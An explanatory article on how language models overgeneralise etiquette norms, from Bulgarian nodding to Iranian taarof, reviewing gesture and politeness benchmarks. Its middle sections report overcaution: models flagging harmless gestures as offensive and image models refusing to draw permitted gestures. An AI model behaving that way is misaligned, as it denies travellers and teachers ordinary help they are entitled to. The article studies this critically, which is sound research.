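# How language models overgeneralise gestures, hospitality and etiquette

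## What are cultural scripts, and how closely do people follow them?

Tourists, exchange students and business travellers ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about manners abroad. They ask how to greet a host, what a hand gesture means, or whether a guest should refuse a second helping. Researchers who check the answers often find that the model gave the best-known rule when a more specific local one applied. The rule may be an American habit, a generalisation about the country that guidebooks repeat, or a custom from a neighbouring country. Such an answer overgeneralises, because it applies a rule to people or situations that the rule does not fit.

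Bulgarians use two sets of head gestures for yes and no side by side, one reversed and one like that of most other Europeans, according to Gochev (2025) in *The Non-Standard and Standard Head Gestures for Agreement and Disagreement*. Which set a person uses depends on the setting and on how much thought the answer takes. Sofia University's guide for foreign students, *The Bulgarians*, gives the well-known rule that a shake of the head means yes and a nod means no. Suppose a traveller asks a hotel receptionist in Sofia whether breakfast comes with the room, and she nods. The traveller then asks a chatbot whether a nod means no in Bulgaria. If the chatbot repeats the rule, the traveller will conclude that breakfast isn't included, though the receptionist may have meant yes.

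### Scripts, practices and norms

A cultural script is a widely circulated account of how people in a place behave, such as the rule about Bulgarian nods. Local practice is what people there do and accept, including how it varies by region, setting and person. A script may describe local practice well or badly. The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard use the term "cultural script" more narrowly, to mean a statement of a norm or attitude as insiders understand it, written in a small vocabulary of simple words that, they argue, every language has. Phrasebook writers, by contrast, usually want a line that a stranger can remember.

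An etiquette norm is a rule about polite conduct that people enforce through approval and disapproval rather than law. Its scope is the people and situations it applies to. For example, a family may expect visitors to take off their shoes in its flat but find it odd if they did so in its shop. Rules about whole countries tend to leave out this scope, and a rule about "India" has to cover regions whose customs differ.

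Some norms call for ritual politeness, which means offers, refusals and compliments that follow a set form and aren't meant literally. For example, a shopkeeper refuses payment but expects the customer to insist, or a guest declines food twice and accepts it the third time. A newcomer who takes these words at face value misunderstands them.

An emblem is a gesture with a conventional meaning that can replace words, such as a thumbs up. *Have Hand Gestures Become Globalized?* (Kukić, 2018) adopts the definition of the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who described emblems as acts with "a direct verbal translation". Most gestures people make are not emblems. *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) lists three of the other classes in Ekman and Friesen's scheme: movements that illustrate speech, movements that regulate conversation, and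 self-touching, such as scratching one's hair. The same movement can belong to two classes. A nod is an emblem when it answers a question and a regulator when it keeps the other person talking. A nod used as a regulator does not commit the listener to anything.

Social psychologists also distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are what people approve of. The two can differ. For example, everyone at a party may praise punctuality despite having arrived forty minutes late. Studies of culture measure one or the other, or something else. Survey questions about whether a behaviour is appropriate, like those used in a study of everyday norms in 90 societies, measure approval and cannot show how often people behave that way. Questions about what a gesture means measure recognition, and people may recognise a gesture they would never make.

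### Where a model gets its rules

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of web pages, books, forums and computer code. They split this text into short pieces called tokens and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable next time. To turn this predictor into an assistant, developers then train it on sample answers and reward answers that score well with human raters, automatic checks or other models. In both stages, the model learns about a receptionist in Sofia from text written by and about Bulgarians, rather than by observing her. Many assistants can also search the web as they answer, but this only gives them more recent text.

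A vision-language model takes in pictures as well as words and answers in words, so a traveller can photograph a gesture and ask about it. A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written description. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) tested both types, along with language models, on the meaning of gestures. In one example, about wishing someone luck in Vietnam, they ask the language model which hand gesture to use, show the vision-language model a picture of a gesture and ask whether it is appropriate, and have the text-to-image model draw a person making a gesture of good luck.

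### Three ways to apply the wrong rule

The Vietnamese question shows what happens when a model applies a foreign default norm. A default norm is the one a model applies when the user names no place, or when the model ignores the place the user named. Americans cross their fingers for luck, but Yerukola and colleagues explain that in parts of Vietnam the gesture can offend people, especially women. An assistant that recommends crossed fingers to someone travelling to Vietnam is applying an American norm.

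The answer about the Sofia receptionist fails differently. It takes the country into account, perhaps too much. The model applies a national stereotype, which extends a familiar rule about a country to everyone in it, whatever their age or the occasion. The rule need not be hostile or even false. Many Bulgarians do nod for no, and the mistake is to treat this as true of all Bulgarians at all times.

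A model can also apply a neighbouring country's custom. In *Motor Signs for 'Yes' and 'No'* (1972), the linguist Roman Jakobson distinguished three systems of head signs in Europe. In his account, most Europeans bend the head forward for yes and turn it from side to side for no. Bulgarians turn the head from side to side for yes and throw it back for no. Greeks in Athens, and people in parts of southern Italy, bend the head forward for yes and throw it back for no. A model that applied a vague rule about reversed nodding in the Balkans to Athens would give travellers the wrong advice that a forward nod means no. It would still be right about the backward toss, which means no in both countries, and this would make the mistake harder to notice.

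A single answer seldom shows which of these errors produced it. If a model answers that a nod in Sofia means yes, the answer may reflect the second set of Bulgarian signs, or the word "Sofia" may have had no effect on it. A tester has to vary the question. If the answer stays the same whichever country the tester names, that points to a default norm. If it changes with the country but never with the setting or the person, a stereotype is the likelier cause. If it is the same for two neighbouring countries whose customs differ, but different for countries farther away, that suggests borrowing.

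All this assumes that what people do differs from their cultural scripts enough to matter. Research on head movements, hand gestures and personal space gives some idea of how much it differs.

### Yes and no in Bulgaria

Gochev, of the University of Veliko Tarnovo, worked from his own observations and illustrated them with scenes from Bulgarian films made between the 1950s and the 2020s. The familiar rule does not mention the chin.

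| Movement of the head | Chin lifts | Chin does not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Up and down | no | yes |
| Left and right | yes | no |

The signs with a lifted chin are the ones that surprise foreigners, and Gochev calls them non-standard because most other peoples lack them. In the non-standard no, the chin rises a little before the head drops. In the non-standard yes, the head swings in a shallow arc and the chin rises at each end, whereas in the standard no the head moves in a flat line, so direction alone does not determine the meaning. Gochev complains that scholars who report the Bulgarian reversal usually get the meaning right and the movement wrong. One Russian reference work, for example, describes the Bulgarian yes in almost the same words as the Russian no.

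The choice of signs also depends on the setting. In quick, informal answers that need no thought, people mostly use the lifted-chin signs. When they weigh an answer first, they mostly use the standard signs, whether at home, in meetings or in televised debates. Teachers nod at a correct answer, and people also tend to use the standard signs for emphatic agreement and refusal. Gochev adds that Western European influence has made the standard signs more popular in informal talk among some residents of the large cities, especially the young, but they have not replaced the lifted-chin signs. The same speaker may use both sets in one exchange.

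Bulgarians avoid confusion over head movements because they nearly always say "yes" or "no" as well. When they don't, they can misread each other. In a 1971 children's film, a boy who has been at school in Brussels shakes his head to say that he does not know a game, and his Bulgarian classmate takes it for a yes. Gochev also cites a story whose narrator watches a man nod and cannot tell whether he means yes or no. The same Bulgarian verbs for moving the head describe both sets of signs, so a writer who wants to be clear has to add "affirmatively" or "negatively".

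This is good evidence that the two systems coexist, but weaker evidence of how often people use each one. Gochev did not count the gestures, and film actors perform gestures that a director wants the audience to understand. He cites one quantitative study, Ts. Boyankina's 2019 study of television interviews, which concluded that speakers expressed approval by moving their heads vertically. That fits his account of formal settings but has little bearing on what people do in informal ones, such as at a market stall.

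Knowing the local script can cause confusion. Jakobson recounts that Russian soldiers in Bulgaria during the war of 1877–78 learned without great effort to use the Bulgarian head movements for yes and no. Their hosts then could not tell whether a Russian was using his own code or theirs. A receptionist may have the same problem with a traveller who has just read about reversed nodding.

Andonova and Taylor (2012), in *Nodding in dis/agreement*, took the Bulgarian reversal as their starting point and asked whether such a habit affects people's feelings when they are not communicating. They did not study how Bulgarians say yes and no, although the paper is an obvious source to cite on the reversal. Twenty-two Americans in Boston and twenty-one Bulgarians in Sofia followed coloured dots across a screen with their heads. The dots moved vertically or horizontally, fast or slowly, and after each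 of the 28 trials the participants rated the colour from 1 to 7 for brightness, how much they liked it and how it made them feel. If habit carried over, vertical movement should have pleased the Americans and horizontal movement the Bulgarians.

The results did not match this prediction. Averaged over the two speeds, the Bulgarians' ratings of how a colour made them feel were about 4.5 after vertical movement and 4.3 after horizontal movement. The Americans' were about 3.9 and 3.8. Both groups gave slightly higher ratings after vertical movement, and the statistical test found no sign that direction affected them differently. Speed did affect them differently, as Bulgarians liked colours more after slow movement (4.29) than after fast (4.01), while the Americans showed no such preference. Andonova and Taylor suggest that Bulgarians may see so much nodding for yes in foreign media that the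 direction of the movement no longer influences them. That would agree with Gochev, but an experiment with 43 people rating dots cannot establish it, and the effect of direction may just be too small for an experiment of this size to detect. The paper assumes that Bulgarians reverse their nods, so it is not evidence that they do.

### A map of European gestures

In 1979 the zoologist Desmond Morris, with Peter Collett, Peter Marsh and Marie O'Shaughnessy, published the broadest field survey of emblems of its time. According to Kukić, it covered twenty gestures and 1,200 adult men, thirty at each of forty locations. The researchers showed the men standard drawings and asked whether people used the gesture locally and what it meant, according to a review of the book, Kirkus Reviews' *Gestures*. Fulltable's *The Twenty Key Gestures* lists the gestures, which include the thumb up, the crossed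 fingers, the ring that Americans read as "OK", and the chin flick, in which the backs of the fingers brush upwards and forwards under the chin.

The chin flick has no single Italian meaning. In a passage from *Manwatching*, reprinted as UEFAP's *Regional Signals*, Morris explains that in France and northern Italy the gesture is an insult, roughly "get lost", while in southern Italy it simply means "no" or "there is nothing". The meaning changes between Rome and Naples. Morris noticed that ancient Greek colonisation stopped along the same stretch and that Greeks still use the gesture in the southern way, and he suggested a link as an intriguing possibility. Tunisians live closer to Naples than to Paris but use the gesture as an insult, as the French do, which he attributed to colonial rule. On this account, a gesture's meaning can depend on who ruled a place long ago, and national borders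 are a poor guide to it.

Most of the differences Morris describes are matters of degree. Tapping the side of the nose usually means "keep this secret" in England and "watch out, they are crafty" in central Italy, but a minority in each place understands it the other way. A guidebook that lists one meaning per country wrongly implies that everyone there shares the majority's interpretation.

The survey included only men, and a sample of thirty is small for estimating proportions. If half of them gave a certain meaning, the true share among local men could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, even with random selection. The men were also reporting what a drawing meant to them, so the maps show more directly which gestures they recognised than which they used.

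The maps are also more than forty years old. For a master's thesis on whether American meanings have since taken over, Kukić gave seventy people from different parts of the world a questionnaire about fifteen emblems. Australians and others from cultures close to the American one tended to give the American meanings, while Turkish participants more readily kept to local meanings for gestures such as the OK ring. The sample is too small to settle the question for any one country, but the pattern suggests that an old rule may be out of date in one place and still hold in another.

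### How close people stand

A well-known script about personal space comes from the anthropologist Edward Hall, who in 1966 divided the world into contact cultures, where people stand closer and touch more, and noncontact cultures, where they keep their distance. He put southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries in the contact group, and North America, northern Europe and Asia in the noncontact group. Much of the early support for this division was anecdotal, and many of the early experiments compared foreign and native students at American universities.

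For *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (2017), Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues surveyed 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries in 2013. They tried to recruit ordinary residents instead of students, using advertisements, personal contacts and shopping malls. Each participant imagined being one of two figures drawn at the ends of a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres, and marked how near the other could come before a conversation became uncomfortable. They did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and someone close to them, and the average distances were 135, 92 and 32 centimetres.

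Countries did differ, which supports the idea that culture matters for personal space but weakens the idea that each country has one characteristic distance. Distances for strangers and acquaintances were fairly closely correlated (0.69), but the correlation between distances for strangers and close companions was only 0.38. According to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017), Romanians wanted the most room from strangers but were among those who stood closest to people they knew well. Model output that describes Romanians only as reserved about space, or only as warm about it, would be half right. Romania's exact rank deserves little weight because the sample was 56 people, 48 of them women, and women on average asked for slightly more distance from strangers than men did.

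The climate result uses the whole data set and fits Hall's grouping less well, since his contact cultures lie mostly in warm places. For every ten degrees of extra average annual temperature, people wanted strangers about 8 centimetres nearer and close companions about 13 centimetres farther away. The generalisation that people in hot countries stand close therefore matches these preferences for strangers but not for close companions.

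Sorokowska and colleagues measured preferred distances on paper, and they point out that people may behave differently when someone actually walks up to them. Calling someone "close" may also have nudged participants towards a short distance on the scale. The drawing didn't show whether the approaching figure was a man or a woman, which would change the answer in many places.

### Is a rough rule better than none?

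Specialists in intercultural training have argued over this kind of simplification for decades. In *Beyond Sophisticated Stereotyping* (2000), an article for managers and those who train them, Joyce Osland and Allan Bird discussed stereotypes that come from research. A trainer describes a country by its position on scales such as individualism or discomfort with uncertainty, and the trainees come away with a credible-sounding summary of millions of people. Osland and Bird collected cases that such summaries fail to predict. Japan scores far above the United States on discomfort with uncertainty, yet Japanese firms were known for short contracts with deliberately vague clauses, while American firms tried to spell out every contingency. In their view, a culture contains competing values and which one prevails depends on the situation, so a newcomer has to learn the situations as well as the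 values.

One defence of stereotypes is that a newcomer has to begin somewhere. The management scholar Nancy Adler had already defended them as a "first best guess", so long as people hold them consciously, keep them descriptive and revise them when they meet individuals. Osland and Bird accepted this but objected to training that stops at stereotypes.

The value of a first guess depends on how often it is right in the newcomer's setting. Suppose a share *p* of the nods a traveller meets in Bulgaria mean no. Reading every nod as no is then right a share *p* of the time, and reading every nod as yes is right the remaining 1 − *p*. The well-known rule that a nod means no is therefore right more often than the traveller's usual reading only when *p* is above one half. By Gochev's account, that is likely in quick, casual exchanges and unlikely in a meeting or a lecture hall, so the same rule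 can both help and mislead a traveller in a single morning, though he gives no figures for hotel desks.

Some better rough rules are just as short. In Bulgaria, a traveller can ignore head movements and wait for the word, *da* for yes or *ne* for no, which works whether the person nods or shakes their head for yes. This rule is also limited to certain places. In neighbouring Greece, the word for yes is *nai*, which sounds almost exactly like the Bulgarian *ne*.

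## How do models misread gestures?

Bad advice about a gesture can lead a traveller to make one that offends people, or to avoid one that nobody minds. Yerukola and colleagues tested models for both mistakes in *Mind the Gesture*. Their dataset, MC-SIGNS, contains 288 pairs of a gesture and a country, such as crossed fingers in Vietnam. The pairs cover 85 countries and 25 gestures, including the thumbs up, the OK ring, the chin flick and showing the soles of one's feet.

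The researchers took 181 of the pairs from travel advisories, exchange programmes, workplace etiquette guides and anthropological studies that list a gesture as offensive somewhere. These sources rarely list places where a gesture is acceptable, so the researchers had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest countries where people might accept gestures that offend Americans. This added 64 pairs, although many of the suggestions proved wrong. The remaining 43 pairs completed the list of gestures for the United States and Canada.

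Next, 268 paid annotators rated the pairs, about five to each. They read the gesture's name and description, looked at two pictures of it, and labelled it hateful, offensive, rude or not offensive in the country concerned. "Hateful" meant that it targets a group, such as women or a religious minority. A pair counted as offensive if at least three annotators chose any of the three negative labels, or if at least one chose "hateful". All five annotators called the fig sign, a fist with the thumb between two fingers, harmless in the United States, where people know it from a children's game. For Indonesia, four called it offensive and one hateful.

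### Asking for a gesture

In one test, the researchers gave models a meaning and a country but not the gesture's name. They used ten gestures that are harmless or friendly in the United States, and asked about countries where the same gestures count as offensive. The task varied by type of model.

| Type of model | Task in the Vietnamese example | What counted as an error | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
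| Text-to-image | Draw a person using a hand to wish someone luck in Vietnam | The picture shows crossed fingers | DALL-E 3: 84.1%; Imagen 3: 60.5% |
| Language | Name the hand gesture for wishing someone luck in Vietnam | The answer includes crossed fingers | From 19.0% (Gemma 2B) to 69.0% (Llama 3.1 8B); GPT-4: 36.2% |
| Vision-language | Look at a picture of crossed fingers and answer whether the user can wish someone luck with it in Vietnam | The answer is yes | 82.8% to 90.5% for five models, including GPT-4o (82.8%); Chameleon: 47.4%; PaliGemma: 15.5%; Phi-3 Vision: 12.9% |

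The language model GPT-4o checked whether the American gesture appeared in each picture and written answer. Two graduate students also checked 100 of the pictures and 200 of the answers. They agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time on the pictures and 96% of the time on the answers, so grading mistakes are unlikely to explain the results.

The text-to-image models give the clearest sign of a default norm, because they had to choose a gesture themselves. DALL-E 3 drew the American gesture about five times in six, even though the prompt named another country. The researchers report no comparable figures for prompts that named no country, so it isn't clear whether naming a country had a small effect or none.

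The written answers are harder to interpret. This measure did not count it as an error when a model invented a gesture or recommended a different offensive one. Gemma 2B had the lowest error rate, but when the researchers asked it directly about gestures, it called nearly all of them offensive in every country. Its low rate is therefore weak evidence that it had learned what people in Vietnam do. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest error rate, yet it struck the best balance among the language models when the question named the gesture. The sample is also small. Every published rate for the language models is a multiple of 1/58, so the test probably covered 58 pairs. GPT-4's 36.2% would then be 21 of the 58, with a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way.

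The vision-language models could go wrong more easily, by agreeing to a gesture the user had already proposed. This version therefore tests whether a model agrees with a bad idea more than whether it would suggest one. Without knowing anything about Vietnam, a model would have an error rate of 100% if it always answered yes and zero if it always answered no. The low rates of Phi-3 Vision and PaliGemma may reflect only a habit of answering no. Asking the same question about countries where the gesture is welcome would have exposed both habits.

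GPT-4o's results suggest that the wording of the question mattered a great deal. When the researchers showed the model a gesture and asked how offensive it was in a given country, the model flagged 87% of the offensive gesture-country pairs. When they asked whether a user could make a gesture there for a friendly purpose, it approved 82.8% of them. The friendly question covered only ten of the 25 gestures, which may account for some of the gap. In *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) asked ten vision-language models what people in pictures from various cultures were thinking and feeling. They warned that some high scores might come from a related bias, a preference for positive, socially constructive answers.

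### Warning about harmless gestures

GPT-4o's 87% comes from MC-SIGNS's other test, which gives the model both the gesture and the country. For example, the model must label crossed fingers in Vietnam as hateful, offensive, rude or not offensive. Language models get the gesture's name and description, while vision-language models get only a picture of it. Recall is the share of offensive gesture-country pairs that a model flags, and specificity is the share of harmless pairs that it doesn't flag.

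GPT-4o had a recall of 87% and a specificity of 42%. Out of 100 offensive pairs and 100 harmless ones, it would flag 87 of the offensive pairs and 58 of the harmless ones, so 60% of its warnings would be right. Most gestures a traveller thinks of making are probably harmless, which makes the warnings less useful. If 100 gestures in 1,000 were offensive, GPT-4o would give 87 correct warnings and 522 false ones, so only one warning in seven would be right. A traveller who followed every warning would seldom offend anyone but would avoid many harmless gestures.

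The language models' recall ranged from 63% to 99%, and their specificity from 1% to 61%. Gemma 2B had the highest recall and the lowest specificity because it flagged almost everything.

The format of the question accounts for some of this. Three of the four possible answers are degrees of offence, so a model choosing at random would flag 75 of every 100 pairs, harmless or not. GPT-4o did better than that on both offensive and harmless pairs. The prompts also encouraged the models to look for offence by telling them to consider regional, religious, generational, historical and minority perspectives. A traveller who just asks whether a thumbs up is fine in Lisbon may get a less cautious answer.

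Describing the setting of a gesture did not help the models. The researchers used GPT-4 to turn the annotators' comments into short scenes, such as a man crossing his fingers at a women's community gathering in Vietnam, and one of them checked and edited the results. For harmless pairs, the scene was one where the gesture was appropriate, so a model that understood the scope of the norm should have warned less often. Instead, specificity fell from 30–42% to 15–33% among the vision-language models that warned too much, and the language models' results barely changed.

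Text-to-image models can't give a rating, so the researchers counted how often they refused to draw the gesture. Imagen 3 refused 47.7% of the offensive pairs and about 30% of the harmless ones. DALL-E 3 rarely refused harmless pairs, but it also refused only 10.7% of the offensive ones, and 4.5% once the prompt included a scene. Whether a model should refuse depends on the picture's purpose. An advertiser planning a campaign in Turkey might welcome a refusal, but a teacher preparing a lesson on gestures to avoid would need the picture.

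### Could both errors have the same cause?

The same models recommend offensive gestures and warn people off harmless ones. Both mistakes could come from repeating the most familiar statement about a gesture and giving too little weight to the country. A model that has to name a gesture for luck has presumably read far more about crossed fingers than about how people in Vietnam wish each other well. When the question names a gesture and a foreign country, the best-known text on the subject is often a warning, since travel advice consists mostly of prohibitions.

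GPT-4o flagged the chin flick in every country in the dataset, including Andorra, where the annotators considered it harmless. GPT-4 likewise flagged showing the soles of one's feet in every country, including Botswana, where the annotators considered it acceptable. Travel advice warns against both gestures, and the models seem to have applied these warnings to places where they do not hold. DALL-E 3's refusals clustered by region as well as by gesture, with the highest rates in Northern Africa and Western Asia.

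Yerukola and colleagues tested GPT-4o on about a dozen gestures that annotators considered harmless in the United States but offensive in another country. GPT-4o was right about 86.7% of them abroad but only 30% in the United States, where it labelled most of them offensive. A model that applied American norms everywhere would have labelled them harmless in both places. GPT-4o seems to treat these gestures as offensive regardless of the country.

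This result doesn't fit the researchers' summary that all the models were better at judging gestures in American contexts, but other results do. DALL-E 3 refused 27–41% of the gestures that offend Americans, but only 8–16% of those that offend people elsewhere. Llama 3.2 11B, a vision-language model, was right 65% of the time about the United States and 48.3% about other countries. American defaults and overextended warnings may both contribute to the errors, in proportions that depend on the model and the question.

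General caution is another possible explanation for the warnings. Developers train assistants to avoid causing offence, and a cautious model would flag any gesture that might offend. This would explain the high overall rate of warnings, but not why they concentrate on particular gestures. The study did not vary the models' training data or training methods, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

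### What did the annotators record?

All these figures treat the annotators' labels as correct. The researchers recruited annotators by United Nations subregion, such as South-eastern Asia or Southern Europe, so a person from one country could rate a gesture in another. The annotators came from 51 countries and the dataset covers 85, so at least 34 countries had no annotator of their own. If people in the Philippines and Thailand judged what offends people in Vietnam, some labels may contain the same mistake as a model that applies one country's custom to its neighbour.

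The instructions also set a low bar for offence. Annotators had to judge whether others in the country might object, rather than give their own opinion. They had to consider whether the gesture was offensive in any one region, whether it had ever been offensive for religious or cultural reasons, and whether it might upset their grandparents or great-grandparents. By that standard, the chin flick would count as offensive throughout Italy because it is offensive in the north, even though Desmond Morris found that it just means "no" in the south. An annotator who had only read that a gesture was rude could also label it offensive and still be following the instructions. Some labels may therefore reflect a gesture's reputation rather than how people react when someone makes it.

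This makes the error rates for suggestions less reliable, because some of the gestures labelled offensive may bother hardly anyone in the country today. But it strengthens the finding about excessive warnings, since a pair counted as harmless only if most annotators had looked for possible offence and found none. The models' prompts covered the same range of sensitivities, so the labels and the answers in the warning test at least follow similar standards.

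Because a single "hateful" label was enough to mark a gesture as offensive, the dataset lists the OK sign as offensive in the United States even though four of five annotators called it harmless there. The fifth called it hateful because white supremacists have used it as a code. A model would therefore be marked wrong for telling an American that the OK sign is fine. The same rule made the quenelle offensive in the United States, where most of the annotators considered it meaningless, though many people in France regard it as a disguised Nazi salute. These are two of the eleven gestures in the comparison that count as offensive to Americans.

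Disagreement went well beyond these cases, with at least 98 of the 288 pairs receiving both a "not offensive" label and a negative one. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.39. The researchers did not expect high agreement on a subjective matter and argued that a safe system should protect the minority who take offence. They repeated the tests with a stricter rule that required a negative label from all five annotators, and found similar patterns. This makes it unlikely that stray "hateful" labels produced the main results, but it cannot correct for annotators who were judging a neighbouring country or repeating a reputation.

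### Tests of newer models

MC-SIGNS tested models from 2024 or earlier. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, September 2026), by some of the same researchers, included newer ones. It contains 3,272 pairs of pictures that differ in one detail that matters in a given country. In one pair from Japan, a guest gives a plate decorated with either four fish or three. Four is unlucky there because it sounds like the Japanese word for death. The model has to label each picture as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral, and it scores only if it gets both right. Random guessing would succeed on about 11% of pairs.

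The labels are better than those in MC-SIGNS in one respect, because all 212 annotators came from the country they were judging. The test covers 16 countries, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least two of the three annotators agreed. The best of 21 vision-language models, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3% of the pairs right, while GPT-5.2 got 22.7% and GPT-4o got 16.3%. Developers have since released stronger models than these.

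This time the models seem to have warned too little rather than too much. The researchers scored their detection of inappropriate behaviour with F1, which combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. GPT-5.2 scored 17.9 out of 100. About 18% of the pictures show a violation, so labelling every picture inappropriate would score about 31. If GPT-5.2's warnings were at least as accurate as random ones, it caught no more than about 18% of the violations. GPT-4o scored 20.5, so by the same reasoning it caught less than a quarter, whereas it had flagged 87% of the offensive pairs in MC-SIGNS.

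So GPT-4o is not simply overcautious. The NormViz prompt is about "social acceptability" and has one negative answer out of three, while the MC-SIGNS prompt is about offensiveness and has three out of four. MC-SIGNS pictures also show only a cropped hand, while NormViz pictures show a whole scene in which the model has to find the detail that matters. When written descriptions replaced the pictures, GPT-5.2's score for violations rose from 17.9 to 56.5, and it got 45.3% of the pairs right. Much of its trouble therefore lay in recognising what the pictures showed, although the descriptions also gave a hint by mentioning the important detail.

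The context in the prompt matters for newer models too. In *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) had a model rate the harm in scenes that look ordinary in most of the world but offend people in one region, sometimes because of a gesture. Its ratings averaged 0.82 points lower out of 10 when it judged without a regional expert's perspective.

NormViz mostly tests manners. "Greetings & Gestures" is one of its eleven themes, alongside dining, footwear, the use of the hands, gift-giving and festivals. The researchers discuss results by theme only for Qwen3-VL, a family of open models that they trained further on 64,000 generated pictures with explanations. That training raised the smaller model's overall score from 14.9% to 27.7%, with a statistically significant gain on greetings and gestures. They report no separate gesture score for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, so NormViz cannot show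 whether these models still recommend crossed fingers in Vietnam.

The United States was one of the harder countries in its results, and 15 of the 21 models did worse on it than on the whole test. The results therefore don't point to a simple American advantage either, though with only 92 American pairs, the lower scores may depend more on the particular pictures than on what the models know.

Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues also took their norms from three existing text datasets and kept only those that a picture could show clearly. About 93% of the pictures are artificial, because photographs of people following or breaking these norms were hard to find. Choosing norms this way favours well-known rules with an obvious visual sign, such as not standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. A model that applied the best-known rule about Japan to everyone in Japan could do very well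 on such a test and still give poor advice about a particular family's table manners.

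## How do models handle ritual offers and refusals?

Ritual politeness is harder to follow than a rule about chopsticks, because people don't mean their words literally. In taarof, the Iranian version, hosts repeat an offer after the guest refuses it, people decline gifts they intend to accept, and someone who receives a compliment plays it down while the other person repeats it. In *We Politely Insist*, Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could take part in these exchanges. When prompted in English, the models usually took the offers literally.

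### The taxi driver's offer

In one example, a taxi driver in Iran ends a ride by saying, "Be my guest this time." This literally means the ride is free, but an Iranian passenger would recognise it as a courtesy and insist on paying. The driver may refuse again, the passenger insists again, and the driver takes the money. A passenger who says thank you and gets out is polite by the standards of many other countries, but leaves the driver unpaid. The driver will be disappointed, according to Iranian Tours' *Taarof*, a tour operator's guide to the custom.

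Refusing every offer would also be a mistake. An employee should at first decline when a boss gets up for coffee and offers a cup, but a chief executive should try a traditional drink that an employee brings to a meeting, because declining could seem disrespectful. A student should taste a cake when a cooking teacher asks for an opinion on it, and a guest of honour at a gala should accept the souvenir. The number of offers also matters. A guest who has already turned down chocolate a couple of times should take a piece once the host says, "I won't take no for an answer."

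This makes it difficult to refuse sincerely. A guest who really is full may have to say so firmly, because the host will take a mild refusal as politeness. Some Iranians avoid the problem by ruling out taarof at the start, so the other person feels free to answer honestly.

### How the models scored

Sadr and colleagues' test, TaarofBench, contains 450 short role-play scenarios. The researchers took 30 kinds of taarof from 15 academic and cultural references, wrote scenarios around them and had GPT-4 produce two variations of each. Five native Persian speakers reviewed the scenarios. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and the rest call for a direct answer. The researchers tell the model that the scene is in Iran, give it a role and ask only for its next line in the conversation.

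GPT-4 also graded the other models' answers. It saw each reply next to the expected behaviour, such as "initially decline the invitation", and judged whether the reply matched. The researchers checked 50 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 94% of them. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as 16%, but even that would not explain the gap between the models and native speakers.

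To measure that gap, the researchers gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers and 11 people who were not Iranian. Heritage speakers typically learn a language from their family while living in a country where most people speak another.

| Who answered | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when directness was expected |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
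| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B further trained on Persian text. The two smallest, Llama 3 and Dorna, did best where taarof was expected, so size alone did not help.

The models' high scores on the direct scenarios are weak evidence that they can recognise when taarof is inappropriate. A model with no exposure to taarof that accepted every offer would also do well on those scenarios, but badly on the others. The non-Iranian participants showed much the same pattern. One of them answered "Excuse me? I said no!" when playing a guest whose host pressed them to take chocolate.

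The models scored highest on gifts and lowest on compliments and requests, where Iranians would be modest or indirect. Sadr and colleagues point out that people in China, Japan and Arab countries also refuse gifts at first, so the models had probably read more about that custom. If so, some of their correct answers about Iran may come from what they learned about other places.

### Polite answers that break the custom

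The models were rarely rude. Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel program that sorts text into four levels of politeness. It rated 84.5% of the replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what taarof required.

In one scenario, a classmate praises a student's handwriting. Llama 3's reply was "Thank you, that means a lot to me," followed by a remark that it had been practising. The wording is gracious, but an Iranian student should play the compliment down. In another, a colleague offers to share lunch, and the model's reply was that it would love to try some, when it should have declined first.

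A program that rates a sentence's tone can't detect these mistakes, because the model is wrong to accept the lunch however politely it does so. Training could also reinforce the mistakes, since human raters who don't know taarof would probably prefer a warm thank-you to a refusal, and rewarding their choices would teach the model to accept.

### Changing the language, the country and the user's gender

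All five models did much better when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. On the scenarios that called for taarof, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33 percentage points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25, Llama 3 13 and Dorna 11. The models had not changed, so they must have learned more about taarof than their English answers showed.

The English prompt may be partly to blame because it places the conversation in Iran without saying that the passenger is Iranian. A model might reasonably play an English-speaking passenger as a foreign visitor, who would thank the driver and leave. That interpretation is much less natural in Persian.

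Language also affects how models turn down users' requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 90% of models' refusals were explicit and that few were preceded by a softening explanation. However, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that in Persian, models often began with an explanation and sometimes never said outright that they were refusing. The LLM judge in that study overlooked Persian refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. If GPT-4 had the same weakness when it graded TaarofBench, the models' true scores in Persian would be higher than the published ones.

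Naming the country made less difference than changing the language. When the researchers removed the words "in Iran" from the English prompts, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 hardly changed, while Llama 3's fell by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5. The three larger models therefore seem to have applied a default norm, giving much the same answers whether or not the prompt said the taxi was in Iran.

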